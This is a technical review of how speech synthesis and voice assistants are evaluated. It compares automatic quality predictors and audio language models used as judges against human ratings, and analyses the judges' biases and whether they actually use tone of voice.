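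One quality score can't reproduce all these rankings. Listeners rated Cartesia Sonic 3.5 above Gemini 3.1 Flash on acoustic quality but below it on expressiveness, so ranking either system higher overall contradicts one of those judgments. The qualities can even conflict. Ayllon and colleagues noticed that some systems kept a steady voice but produced only a weak version of the laugh, gasp or scream in the instructions. Such a system would earn a good identity score partly because its acting was weak.

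Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement in *AVBench*, a benchmark for models that generate video with sound. Four experts compared clips made from the same prompt and chose a winner for each of ten qualities. For audio quality, win rates based on NISQA scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the experts' choices. For the realism of speech, the correlation was 0.97 using a detector of synthetic voices.

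Three features of the design make high correlations easy to obtain. Each measure is compared only with votes on the quality it is meant to capture. The votes are averaged into a single win rate per system, which largely removes errors on individual clips. Most importantly, each correlation is based on only four systems. With four systems, if the scores and win rates were unrelated and normally distributed, every Pearson value from −1 to 1 would be equally likely, so a correlation of at least 0.80 in either direction would occur 20% of the time. The 0.97 correlation is better evidence, though it is one of ten.

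*AVBench* also supports the case against a single score. On its normal test set, NISQA ranks the four systems, from best to worst, as Kling 2.6, Wan 2.6, Veo 3 Fast and Sora 2. The realism detector ranks them as Sora 2, Veo 3 Fast, Kling 2.6 and Wan 2.6, which reverses five of the six pairs. If both track the experts as closely as the correlations suggest, the experts must also have ranked the systems very differently for clean sound than for realistic speech.

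### From clips to conversations

Most of these tests use isolated sentences, but people talking to an assistant hear many replies in a row. Xu and colleagues tested whether scores for single utterances predict how natural a whole conversation sounds. They used two sets of recordings. The first had 6,579 dialogues of about 49 seconds, in which the same synthesiser produced both voices, and the second had 490 recordings of people talking with a system that can listen while it speaks. At least five people rated each recording from 1 to 5. Xu and colleagues also cut the recordings into utterances, scored each utterance with NISQA and UTMOSv2, and combined the scores in several ways.

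On the synthetic dialogues, the average NISQA score had a Pearson correlation of −0.18 with the rated naturalness of the conversation, and UTMOSv2 had −0.19. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that the predictors gave higher scores to formal speech than to chatty speech, while people found chatty speech more natural in a conversation. They didn't test this by varying formality alone. One synthesiser made all the dialogues, so the result applies to comparing conversations rather than ranking systems.

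For the live recordings, raters heard both sides of each conversation but judged only the system's. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.15 with the conversation's average UTMOSv2 score and 0.31 with its lowest score. One badly broken utterance probably spoiled the whole conversation for the raters. A clip predictor can detect that sort of damage, but averaging dilutes it. If nine utterances score 4 and one scores 1, the average is still 3.7.

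A clip score also leaves out anything that depends on what came before, such as a switch of accent between replies or a cheerful answer to bad news. A pleasant voice that starts two seconds late can score as well as a prompt one. Over a long passage, a voice can slowly drift or lose its pacing, and Ayllon and colleagues found that strong performance on short passages didn't guarantee stability on long ones. A robotic or unnatural style was the most common complaint in the live conversations that Gan and colleagues studied. Listeners may notice a repeated intonation pattern only after several replies.

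Xu and colleagues trained a new predictor that receives the two speakers on separate channels. On the synthetic dialogues, its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the naturalness of the whole conversation and 0.57 with the naturalness of the system's side. On the live recordings, which it was not trained on, the correlation was only 0.29. A version given only the system's audio did slightly better, at 0.36, possibly because the users in the training data were synthetic and the users in the live recordings were real people.

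## When does a model used as a judge rank speech systems as people do?

A model judge can rank a varied group of speech systems much as people do, even if it gets many individual comparisons wrong. In the best-known study, the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking and the human ranking reached 0.91. Agreement this close requires the judge's mistakes to be unrelated to which system it is evaluating. Agreement is much weaker among systems of similar quality.

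### Setting up a judge

*SpeechCritic* (2026) describes two main ways to create a judge. Developers can train a dedicated evaluator or prompt an existing audio model. To prompt a model, a developer writes instructions, attaches the audio and asks for a verdict in a format that a program can read.

In AudioJudge, Manakul and colleagues compared pointwise prompts, which ask for a rating of a single clip, with pairwise prompts. They used three collections of clips that listeners had already rated. With pairwise prompts, GPT-4o-Audio chose the clip with the higher listener rating in 65.5% to 70.5% of pairs. When it rated each clip separately from 1 to 5, it gave that clip the higher rating in only 46.5% to 52.8% of pairs, counting ties as half right. Its ratings were typically off by about 1.8 points.

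A pairwise prompt needs at least two audio clips, or three if the judge also hears the user's request. The developer can attach them as separate files or join them into one file with a pause or tone between clips. The prompt can also include worked examples, pairs with the correct answer supplied. In the set-up with the best average accuracy, one audio file contained four example pairs, the prompt listed their answers in text, and a second file contained the pair to judge.

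Manakul and colleagues also tried splitting the task among three judges, all the same model with different instructions. One considers only the words, as if reading a transcript. Another considers only the delivery, such as tone, rhythm and accent, and the third considers only sound quality, such as clarity and glitches. Each judge chooses between two replies and the majority decides, so the judges of words and sound quality can outvote the judge of delivery.

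### Accuracy on single pairs

Manakul and colleagues first tested GPT-4o-Audio on single pairs of clips. In three tests, it had to judge whether two recordings of a word had the same pronunciation, which of two clips was faster, and whether two clips came from the same speaker. In the other three, it had to pick the clip that listeners had rated higher. Each test had 187 to 200 pairs, and two people who had not worked on the original labels took the same tests.

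| Test | Basic prompt | Clips joined | Clips joined, four examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pronunciation? | 46.0% | 66.0% | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| Which is faster? | 46.9% | 54.2% | 55.3% | 77.8% |
| Same speaker? | 61.5% | 64.0% | 70.0% | 83.0% |
| Naturalness, synthetic English | 70.5% | 72.5% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Quality, Mandarin in noise | 70.5% | 70.5% | 74.5% | 78.0% |
| Pronunciation, synthetic Thai | 65.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% | 77.5% |
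| Average | 60.2% | 65.4% | 66.9% | 76.2% |

With the basic prompt, the model did no better than chance on pronunciation and speaking rate. Joining the two clips raised its accuracy on pronunciation by 20 points and accounted for most of the improvement in the average. Adding four examples to the joined clips raised the average by only 1.5 points, which could be random variation. Using four examples without joining the clips left the average at 60.2%. The model still scored more than 20 points below people on speaking rate.

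For comparison, Manakul and colleagues also included networks trained to predict listeners' ratings in the last three tests: UTMOS; MOSANET+, which uses features from a speech recogniser; and a version of the audio model SALMONN further trained on ratings.

| Method | Listeners' time behind the ratings | English | Mandarin | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTMOS | 100 hours | 77.5% | 71.5% | 53.5% |
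| MOSANET+ | 25 hours | 85.0% | 77.5% | 62.5% |
| SALMONN, further trained | 650 hours | 82.0% | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o-Audio, four examples | under 12 minutes | 71.0% | 74.5% | 64.0% |

The trained networks were more accurate than the prompted judge on English, and MOSANET+ was also more accurate on Mandarin, but all three networks did much worse on Thai, which they weren't trained on. The prompted judge's accuracy varied less across languages. But on Thai it judged only three more pairs out of 200 correctly than MOSANET+, and people were far more accurate than both. The estimate of under 12 minutes covers only the worked examples, not the data used to train GPT-4o-Audio.

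On English, MOSANET+ was right 85.0% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the two people. This is possible because the correct answer was the average of many listeners' ratings, and any one person's taste differs somewhat from that average. The accuracy of a few people is therefore a useful comparison, but a model can exceed it.

### Agreement on whole systems

Manakul and colleagues tested rankings on two collections. For the first, they took text conversations from Chatbot Arena that visitors had already voted on and converted them to speech with a synthesiser. They instructed the judge to ignore the voice. Since the voters had read the replies, this tests whether a model can judge the content of an answer from audio.

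The second collection, SpeakBench, has 82 spoken instructions that call for a particular delivery or sound, such as whispering a bedtime story, speeding up during a countdown or whistling a tune. Thirteen systems replied, including pipelines and speech-to-speech systems. Four annotators made 508 judgements comparing replies from random pairs of systems. The judge compared each system's replies with GPT-4o-Audio's to give each system a win rate. The table gives Spearman correlations with people's rankings.

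| Set-up | Spoken Chatbot Arena: GPT-4o-Audio | Spoken Chatbot Arena: Gemini 2.5 Flash | SpeakBench: GPT-4o-Audio | SpeakBench: Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.902 | 0.805 | 0.731 | 0.846 |
| One judge, joined clips and examples | 0.931 | 0.877 | 0.775 | 0.857 |
| Three judges | – | – | 0.802 | 0.912 |
| Three judges, joined clips and examples | – | – | 0.846 | 0.857 |

The 0.912 result is the best of eight on SpeakBench. Examples improved GPT-4o-Audio's three-judge ranking but worsened Gemini's, and there were only 13 systems to rank, so it is hard to say which set-up is best.

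Large differences between the systems also raise the correlation. When people judged the systems, win rates ranged from 12% for Moshi to 80% for GPT-4o-Audio, and the model used as a judge easily told the best systems from the worst. Among the seven systems people liked best, ρ is only 0.54. The model ranked a pipeline built on Llama 3 third, while people ranked it seventh.

The judge may not be at fault there, because the human votes don't settle the order of the systems people ranked fourth to seventh either. Those systems' win rates in the human votes lie between 56.4% and 59.5%, but each system took part in about 78 human judgements, which gives a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points.

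### How a mediocre judge can produce a good ranking

Suppose people prefer system A to system B in 70% of pairs, and a judge matches their choice in 65% of pairs, whichever system they chose. The judge picks A when it correctly follows a choice of A (0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5% of pairs) and when it wrongly reverses a choice of B (0.30 × 0.35 = 10.5%). In total it picks A in 56% of pairs. In general, if p is the share of pairs in which people prefer A and a is the judge's accuracy,

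Judge's share for A = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − a)

The judge makes A's lead look much smaller than it is, but A is still ahead. With 40 pairs, the judge picks A in most of them about 78% of the time, counting an even split as half. With 400 pairs, this rises to about 99%.

The spoken Chatbot Arena conversations show this effect. GPT-4o-Audio gave the same verdict as the voter on only 55.6% of all 7,800 conversations, compared with 33% expected from guessing among "first", "second" and "tie". Yet its ranking of the systems correlated at 0.97 with the voters' ranking. On the random sample of 1,000 conversations used for the table, the correlation was 0.90. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 0.97 on the full set and 0.81 on the sample. Part of the reason for the higher correlation on the full set is that more votes also make the human ranking more stable.

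Real errors are rarely as uniform as the calculation assumes. The judge built by Song and colleagues ordered four synthesisers correctly despite many wrong choices, and its win rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with people's. It put Qwen3-TTS 14.6 points too low and OmniVoice 13.4 points too high, which moved both towards the middle, as the formula predicts. But its win rates for the other two were within a point of people's, although the formula predicts a drop for CosyVoice3 from 56.7% to about 52%. The judge's accuracy evidently varied with the system, but in this case that didn't change the order.

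Averaging over more pairs doesn't help a judge that is only guessing. If a is 0.5, the judge's share for A is 50% whatever people prefer. A judge that scores 46% on pronunciation therefore can't rank systems by pronunciation, however many words it is tested on. It could rank the systems on SpeakBench because two replies there can differ in many ways, some of them obvious. For example, a system that misunderstands a request to whistle will probably lose on its words alone.

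A judge also agrees more often with several people's combined verdict on a pair than with one person's, because one person's verdict is partly a matter of taste. In *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for speech with several speakers, a judge agreed with individual annotators 65% to 73% of the time, depending on the quality they were assessing, and with the annotators' most common answer 66% to 82% of the time. Some of that improvement comes from leaving out cases where no two annotators agreed, which were probably the hardest.

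### Length, wording and loudness

More data can make the ranking less accurate if the judge's errors consistently favour one system. Suppose the judge in the example also favours long answers and B's answers are longer, which lowers the share of pairs in which it picks A by eight percentage points, to 48%. It then identifies the system people prefer about 40% of the time with 40 pairs, 21% with 400 and less than 1% with 4,000.

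Manakul and colleagues looked for a bias towards longer replies in pairs that voters had called a tie and in which one reply was at least five tokens (words or parts of words) longer. GPT-4o-Audio chose the longer reply in 49.3% of these pairs and the shorter one in 37.9%. Three Gemini models also favoured the longer reply, although the prompt instructed every judge not to let length influence it. Manakul and colleagues argue that the bias didn't greatly affect the ranking because ties made up only about a fifth of the pairs and the bias didn't favour particular systems. If one developer trained its system to give long answers, the bias would favour that system.

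Newer judges still have this problem, but the cause may be wording more than duration. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four models trained to judge speech. They had the same synthetic voice read two sentences with the same meaning, one concise and one more elaborate. The table averages the results for the five models that can compare pairs, with ties counted as half.

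| Comparison | Preference for the first version |
|---|---|
| Elaborate or concise | 71% |
| Elaborate or concise padded with silence to the same length | 70% |
| Concise padded with silence, or concise alone | 41% |
| Concise said twice, or concise once | 46% |

Extra silence and repetition didn't help a clip win, so the judges were responding to the fuller wording. Listeners preferred the elaborate version only 55% of the time, which is not clearly different from an even split. The human figure comes from 18 pairs, but the 16-point gap between judges and listeners is twice the bias that reversed the ranking in the calculation above.

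A judge's bias lowers its agreement with people only if people don't share it. When Huo and colleagues made one copy of a clip 6 decibels louder, the judges preferred the louder copy 58% of the time and listeners preferred it 61% of the time. A judge with this bias would agree with listeners, but a developer could get better ratings from both by turning up the volume. Huo and colleagues therefore recommend equalising loudness and trimming silence before any comparison. The judges' explanations can't replace these controls. One judge's choices changed with the volume, but its explanations never included words such as "loud" and "quiet".

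People favour longer answers too. In *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers multi-turn conversations, human judges chose the longer reply 12.9 percentage points more often. Among the model judges, the gap was 14.2 points for GPT-4o Realtime, 17.3 for Qwen-Omni-Turbo and 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Du and colleagues conclude that model judges have a stronger length bias than people, but only Qwen-Omni-Turbo's gap was much larger than the human one. The longer replies may also have been better, so the human gap may not be purely a bias.

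### The order of the clips

Order bias is easy to detect by presenting the same pair twice with the clips swapped. A judge that answers "the second" both times is choosing by position. GPT-4o-Audio did this in 49.2% of pairs when Manakul and colleagues asked which clip was faster, which helps explain why its accuracy was at chance. When asked about the naturalness of synthetic English, it chose the first clip both times in 33.5% of pairs and the second both times in 5.0%. The effect was smaller when Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the content of answers, where it changed its choice of clip in 12.6% of pairs.

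Manakul and colleagues grouped the English pairs by the difference between listeners' ratings and found that order bias grew as the difference shrank. The bias is therefore strongest when comparing systems of similar quality, which is when a developer most needs a reliable verdict.

In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran the swap test on six newer judges. They joined the clips in each pair with a tone between them. One test paired a clean clip with a very noisy one, and another used 60 pairs of clips that listeners had rated at least one point apart in naturalness.

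| Judge | Same position both times, clean or noisy | Same position both times, naturalness | Correct, naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5% | 42% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Omni (instruct) | 38% | 55% | 58% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| GPT-Audio 1.5 | 97% | 76% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Omni (thinking) | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Voxtral Small | 60% | 87% | 48% |

Three of the six models chose the clip in the same position almost every time, even when one clip was full of noise. Gemini 3 Flash mostly based its choices on the sound, but it chose by position in 42% of the naturalness pairs, even though listeners had heard a clear difference.

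Running every pair in both orders makes position bias much less harmful. A judge that always chooses the first clip will then give each system half the wins, which adds no information but favours neither system. The developer can also discard verdicts that change when the clips are swapped. For Gemini 3 Flash, position decided 42% of naturalness pairs. Those verdicts were right in one order and wrong in the other, so they contribute 21 points of its 69% accuracy. The remaining 48 points come from the other 58% of pairs, so its consistent verdicts were right about 83% of the time. By the same calculation, GPT-Audio's consistent verdicts were right only 58% of the time.

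Joining the two clips into one file helped the older GPT-4o-Audio, but it does not help every model. Park and colleagues found that GPT-Audio chose the same position in 76% of the naturalness pairs when the clips were joined and in 42% when they were separate files, and its accuracy was near chance either way. Gemini 3 Flash was 88% accurate at recognising which of two clips matched a speaker when the clips were joined, but it chose the same position every time when they were separate.

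### Judging replies in conversation

Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at first concluded in *S2S-Arena* that speech models weren't ready to act as judges. Twenty-two people had compared spoken replies from six systems on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, reciting tongue twisters and discussing symptoms. In a test of speech models as judges, GPT-4o Realtime agreed with people on 30.2% of the pairs and Qwen2-Audio on 25.6%. Two people who judged the same pairs agreed on 83.7%. GPT-4o Realtime gave consistent verdicts on repeated runs only 58.1% of the time.

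People had to choose one of two replies, so random choices would have matched theirs about half the time. Agreement of 30% therefore suggests a problem with the procedure as well as with the models' ability to process audio. Jiang and colleagues converted the judging instructions to speech, and the models may often have failed to give a usable answer.

A 2026 revision of the study reports much better results with newer judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 82.9% of 432 comparisons and Qwen2.5-Omni on 73.1%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66 for Gemini and 0.47 for Qwen. Gemini's agreement rate is almost equal to the 83.7% agreement between people, but only about 43 pairs had two human judges, so the human figure is uncertain by about 11 points. Many of the comparisons were also easy. In the original study, the highest- and lowest-ranked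 systems were 651 Elo points apart, so the better one should win about 98% of the time.

*MTalk-Bench* is a harder test because several of its systems are close in quality. Du and colleagues collected 1,602 human votes on ten systems and on recordings of people answering the same users. People also scored replies against a checklist of seven to nine yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply was relevant. Three model judges did both tasks from the audio. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each judge's overall ranking and people's, calculated from the published scores.

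| Judge | Votes between pairs | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 0.58 | 0.81 |

With 11 entries, chance often produces correlations of up to about 0.6, so the judges' votes are weak evidence that judges agree with people. The checklist worked better, presumably because a specific question leaves less room for a judge's own preferences. Two weak systems, Moshi and AnyGPT, also scored far below the rest on the checklist, which made part of the ranking easy. People's votes and checklist scores correlated at 0.91, so the difference between the two methods doesn't explain why the judges' votes matched people's so poorly.

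Du and colleagues found that the judges' votes matched people's well when one system was much better than the other, but poorly when the two were close. People's votes ranked the human recordings fifth of 11, while the three judges ranked them ninth, tenth and last. The judges did worst on non-verbal cues, where their agreement with people was close to zero unless a transcript described the sounds.

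## Can model judges hear tone, emphasis and emotion?

The strongest judges can often tell which of two clearly different deliveries fits a description, but they frequently ignore a speaker's voice when deciding which reply suits it. Their measured agreement with people depends largely on what information they were given in advance and how different the recordings were.

### Judges that agreed with people

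In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had four speech systems read 20 sentences with style instructions, such as stressing a word, sobbing or changing pace halfway through. Each model judge received the sentence, the required style and the recording, and scored it from 1 to 5, with 1 for wrong words, 2 for the right words with none of the style, and 5 for the right words with all of it. Four people used the same scale. In a second task, each system acted out a dialogue between two characters, and the raters scored how well the speaking style fitted the situation, with no particular style named. The table shows the average Pearson correlation between two raters.

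| Raters compared | Style instructions | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.596 | 0.253 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and a person | 0.640 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o-Audio and a person | 0.355 | 0.305 |

Gemini agreed with a person slightly better than a second person did, but this doesn't make it as good as a panel of people. A single person's ratings are noisy, while Chiang and colleagues reduced the noise in Gemini's by combining five runs. If each person's rating is a shared judgment plus independent noise, a judge that matched the shared judgment perfectly would correlate with individual raters at the square root of the correlation between two people. That square root is 0.77 for style instructions and 0.50 for role-play, and Gemini's correlation is lower in both cases.

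Some of the faults in this test were also visible in a transcript, such as when two of the systems sometimes read the word "sigh" aloud instead of sighing. Gemini and the human raters all put GPT-4o-Audio first, but people ranked GPT-4o-mini-audio second and Gemini ranked it last. That disagreement means little, because people's averages for the three weaker systems ranged only from 2.15 to 2.39.

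*SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested five speech systems on about 1,000 requests in Chinese and English, covering more than 100 vocal features. A model judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compared each system's reply with a baseline system's reply. The judge received the transcript of the request and the target features, for example "sarcastic tone", and had to point to moments in the audio that supported its verdict. People judged 416 of the pairs. The Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking and the human ranking was 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English.

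Those figures show that the judge ranked the five systems in the same order as people did, except that it swapped two adjacent systems in Chinese. A random order would match people's ranking at least that closely 5 times in 120. The systems were also far apart in quality: the judge's overall scores in Chinese ranged from 14 to 71 out of 100.

For *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) wrote neutrally worded requests and had synthesisers speak each one in two contrasting ways. In one example, the user says, once happily and once angrily, that the city plans to build a mall nearby. In the judge, a speech recogniser transcribes the request and the reply, other models describe the voices in words, and a text model uses the transcripts and descriptions to score the reply from 1 to 5. Three experts scored replies to 200 requests in each of four categories: age, gender, emotion and sarcasm. The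 table gives Pearson correlations with the experts' scores.

| Judge | Emotion | Sarcasm | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-audio, listening directly | 0.612 | 0.541 | 0.618 |
| Staged, true labels for the user's voice, nothing about the reply's voice | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.757 |
| Staged, true labels for the user's voice, description of the reply's tone | 0.760 | 0.779 | 0.776 |
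| Staged, predicted labels for the user's voice, description of the reply's tone | 0.684 | 0.703 | 0.723 |

The staged judge clearly beats direct listening, but this is limited evidence that it can hear tone. The version in the second row had the correct description of the user's voice and no information about how the reply sounded, yet it scored only 0.019 below the best version. Most of the agreement therefore came from checking whether the reply's words suited the user's mood, which the description had already supplied.

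The same judge ranked eight sources of replies almost exactly as people did, with 27 of 28 pairs in the same order (τ = 0.93). One source was deliberately bad and scored about 1.2, which made part of the ranking easy. But the judge's scores were sometimes far from people's. In the emotion category, it gave the three speech-to-speech systems 3.5 to 3.7, while people gave them 2.4 to 2.7.

### Telling two deliveries apart

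*ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,175 pairs of clips to test only whether a judge can compare voices on a named quality, leaving out the question of what to reply. The judge has to pick which clip is whispered, which stresses a given word, which is faster, or which sounds like a child or a man. The correct answer can also be a tie, when both clips fit the description or neither does. Six people judged a sample of 250 pairs.

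People were right 79.2% of the time, while the five model judges averaged 47.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate judge, at 61.5%. The next table separates pairs with a correct winner from ties.

| Quality | Winner: people | Winner: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Winner: GPT-4o-Audio | Tie: people | Tie: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tie: GPT-4o-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 86.0% | 79.0% | 69.0% | 85.3% | 18.0% | 3.8% |
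| Emphasis | 95.3% | 82.3% | 74.5% | 76.0% | 19.3% | 15.3% |
| Age | 66.7% | 77.5% | 61.0% | 38.7% | 35.5% | 8.7% |
| Gender | 86.0% | 84.9% | 65.3% | 75.3% | 43.4% | 13.2% |
| Speaking rate | 91.0% | 88.9% | 77.6% | – | – | – |

Nearly all of Gemini's deficit comes from ties. It averages 82.5% on pairs with a winner, where people average 85.0%, but 29% on ties, where people average 69%. The comparison on pairs with a winner slightly favors Gemini, because a judge that seldom answers "tie" will guess correctly half the time when it can't detect a difference, while a careful person who hears no difference will answer "tie" and be marked wrong.

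All the emphasis ties and half the style ties were pairs in which neither clip met the description, but the model judges usually named a winner. This error matters most when a developer wants to know whether a system can whisper at all.

Jeon and colleagues also argue that model judges of style rely heavily on the words. Gemini was right on 83.8% of style pairs when both clips had the same transcript and on 36.6% when the transcripts differed, while people scored about 86% and 85%. The published figures suggest that most of Gemini's gap comes from the problem with ties. SpeechJudge, a model trained to judge naturalness, got only 1.7% of the style ties right but 65.6% of the same-transcript pairs, so few of those pairs can have been ties. If none were, Gemini's accuracy on different-transcript pairs with a winner was about 74%, which reduces the gap from 47 points to about ten. For GPT-4o-Audio,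 the same calculation gives slightly higher accuracy when the transcripts differ than when they match.

### The same words in a different voice

A cleaner way to find out whether a judge uses the voice is to keep the words fixed and change only the delivery. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, call this a counterfactual audit. They took 189 sentences that could carry different emotions, had a synthesiser speak each in two of them, and wrote a reply suited to each version. (*DEAF* (2026) makes the words misleading instead. It has sentences, some containing emotion words, spoken in angry, happy, neutral and sad voices, so that words and voice can conflict.)

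In an invented item of the same kind, a user says "I'm fine", once calmly and once in distress. Reply A is "Good, let's carry on then." Reply B is "We can stop for a minute if you'd like." In the one-context test, which resembles how developers use judges in practice, the judge gets one recording and both replies and must choose the better reply. The right answer is B for the distressed recording and A for the calm one. A judge that uses only the words will choose the same reply both times and score 50%.

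In the paired test, the judge receives both recordings and both replies and has to match them. It can't choose B every time, and because the two recordings contain identical words, it is obvious that the match depends on the voice. A judge that passes this test and fails the one-context test can distinguish the voices but doesn't use the difference when it has only one of them.

Two further tests help identify why a judge fails. In the first, the judge hears the recording and chooses which of two named emotions it expresses, which tests hearing alone. In the second, the judge reads a transcript labelled with the correct emotion and chooses the better reply, which tests only whether it knows how to respond. Miller and colleagues also ran a staged version, in which the judge first names the emotion and then chooses a reply using text that includes its own label. The figures below are for all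 the sentences, with the judge instructed to attend only to tone. Chance is 50% throughout.

| Test, as it would apply to "I'm fine" | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-context: which reply suits this recording? | 65.3% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| Paired: which reply goes with which recording? | 91.0% | 86.0% | 55.9% |
| Hearing: is the speaker distressed or calm? | 76.5% | 82.0% | 59.0% |
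| Responding: the text says "distressed"; which reply? | 96.6% | 94.3% | 92.6% |
| Staged: name the emotion, then choose from text | 74.3% | 78.4% | 56.1% |

GPT-4o mostly fails at hearing. It chooses the right reply when told the emotion, but identifies the emotion in only 59% of recordings. Gemini's problem is different. If H is the accuracy on the hearing test and R the accuracy on the responding test, a judge that simply did one step after the other would be right when both steps succeed or when two errors cancel:

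Expected accuracy = H·R + (1 − H)(1 − R)

For Gemini 3 Pro, this gives 0.765 × 0.966 + 0.235 × 0.034 = 74.7%, almost exactly its staged result. It scores nine points lower when it judges directly. With "I'm fine", for example, it might label the recording "distressed" when asked, identify reply B as right for a distressed user, and still choose A. Gemini 3 Pro passed both separate tests but got the judgment wrong on 19% of items, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 26%.

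Without the instruction to attend only to tone, Gemini 3 Pro scored 55.2% on the one-context test, and no judge did better. The task is also hard for some people. Individual annotators scored between 62% and 100% on samples of 50 items, and non-native English speakers scored lowest. Gemini 3 Pro's best result is near the bottom of that range. Synthetic speech doesn't seem to explain the failures, since the pattern of errors was similar on recordings of real people.

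Miller and colleagues then tested whole conversations. A user might ask for a hotel and later a train, and get a poor answer to each. In one version the user starts to sound frustrated after the hotel answer, and in the other after the train answer. The words before the final reply are the same in both versions, and the right reply addresses the failure that caused the change of tone. People scored 88% to 92%. No judge exceeded 54.5% on the one-context test, although Gemini 3 Flash reached 79.4% on the paired test when told to look for a change of emotion. Difficulty hearing the emotion does not explain all the errors, because Gemini 3 Pro chose the right reply only 70.3% of the time even with the correct emotion written beside every turn.

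### Judging meaning and judging sound

*WavAlign* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared how well model judges rate the meaning and the sound of the same answers. Two speech systems, VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio, each answered 40 prompts about eight times. People rated each answer's meaning from the transcript and its sound from the audio, including clarity, fluency, pacing and emotional fit. Five model judges did the same. The table shows each judge's average Spearman correlation with people's ratings among answers to the same prompt.

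| Judge | VITA-Audio: meaning | VITA-Audio: sound | Kimi-Audio: meaning | Kimi-Audio: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Every judge did worse on sound than on meaning for both VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio, partly because repeated answers to the same prompt differed less in sound. People's ratings of these answers had an average variance of 0.39 for sound and 1.07 for meaning with VITA-Audio, and 0.51 and 0.91 with Kimi-Audio. Across all of Kimi-Audio's answers, which differed more, Gemini 3 Flash's ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with people's for both meaning and sound. Most of the judges that did well in other studies were also comparing recordings that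 differed noticeably.

### Is checking easier than listening?

Ayllon and colleagues attribute such mixed results to whether judges have a stated target to check the speech against; they do well with one and badly with only the audio. The study compared seven judges with human raters on synthetic speech. For expressiveness, the average correlation with people was 0.47, but it fell to 0.25 without the tests that had an explicit textual clue, such as an instruction to sound angry or a sentence whose words made the emotion plain. Agreement was also low on qualities with no stated answer, such as whether a furious voice still sounds like the same speaker.

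When the clip is an actor saying "I'm fine", the prompt in the easy version specifies that the speaker should sound distressed, and the judge decides whether the clip succeeds. In the hard version, the judge rates how convincing the performance is without being given the intended emotion, so it must also work out what the actor was trying to convey.

The drop from 0.47 to 0.25 may overstate the effect. Clips made to a clear instruction tend to succeed or fail obviously, and Ayllon and colleagues note that correlations were lower on clips where the human raters disagreed with one another, so some of the drop probably comes from less consistent human scores. Chiang and colleagues' results have the same problem. Gemini's correlation with people halved from style instructions to role-play, but so did the correlation between people. Gemini reached 83% of the 0.77 ceiling calculated earlier for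 clips with a stated style, and 63% of the 0.50 ceiling for clips without one. The remaining gap fits the explanation, though it rests on few recordings.

Studies of voice systems support this. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested whether 23 systems act differently when the voice carries information that the words don't. Eleven did so more than a pipeline working from transcripts, and nearly all of the effect came from items that stated the rule to follow. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) compared recordings with plain transcripts and with transcripts that named the emotion in brackets, as in "The speaker says (with sadness)". Models did better with the recording than with the plain transcript, but best with the labeled transcript.

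Two results don't fit the idea that judges' success depends on being told which quality to check. Jeon and colleagues always named the quality, but the judges still failed to notice when neither clip had it. In Miller and colleagues' paired test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 91% without being told which emotion to listen for.

The successful cases all have a large audible difference and a task that indicates the answer depends on the voice. The task can indicate this by stating how the speech should sound or by including a second recording of the same words. A judge scoring one reply to one distressed user has neither, unless a person has labelled the recording first. A developer who tests a judge only on instructed styles will therefore overestimate how well it will do on ordinary conversations.

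### Teaching a judge to listen

The staged approach is the simplest remedy and needs no training. In Miller and colleagues' test, it raised accuracy by 9 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 18 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o gained only about 2 points, because the approach can't give a model an ability it lacks.

Yang and colleagues used a method they call PolyTone to train the models that label emotion and other qualities in their staged judge. The training set contains the same sentence in several styles, so a model that guesses the emotion from the words will be wrong on some versions and has to use the sound. Compared with training on sentences that each appeared once, this raised the judge's correlation with people from 0.645 to 0.684 for emotion and from 0.669 to 0.703 for sarcasm. For age, the change was only 0.004, presumably because a child's voice is already easy to recognise.

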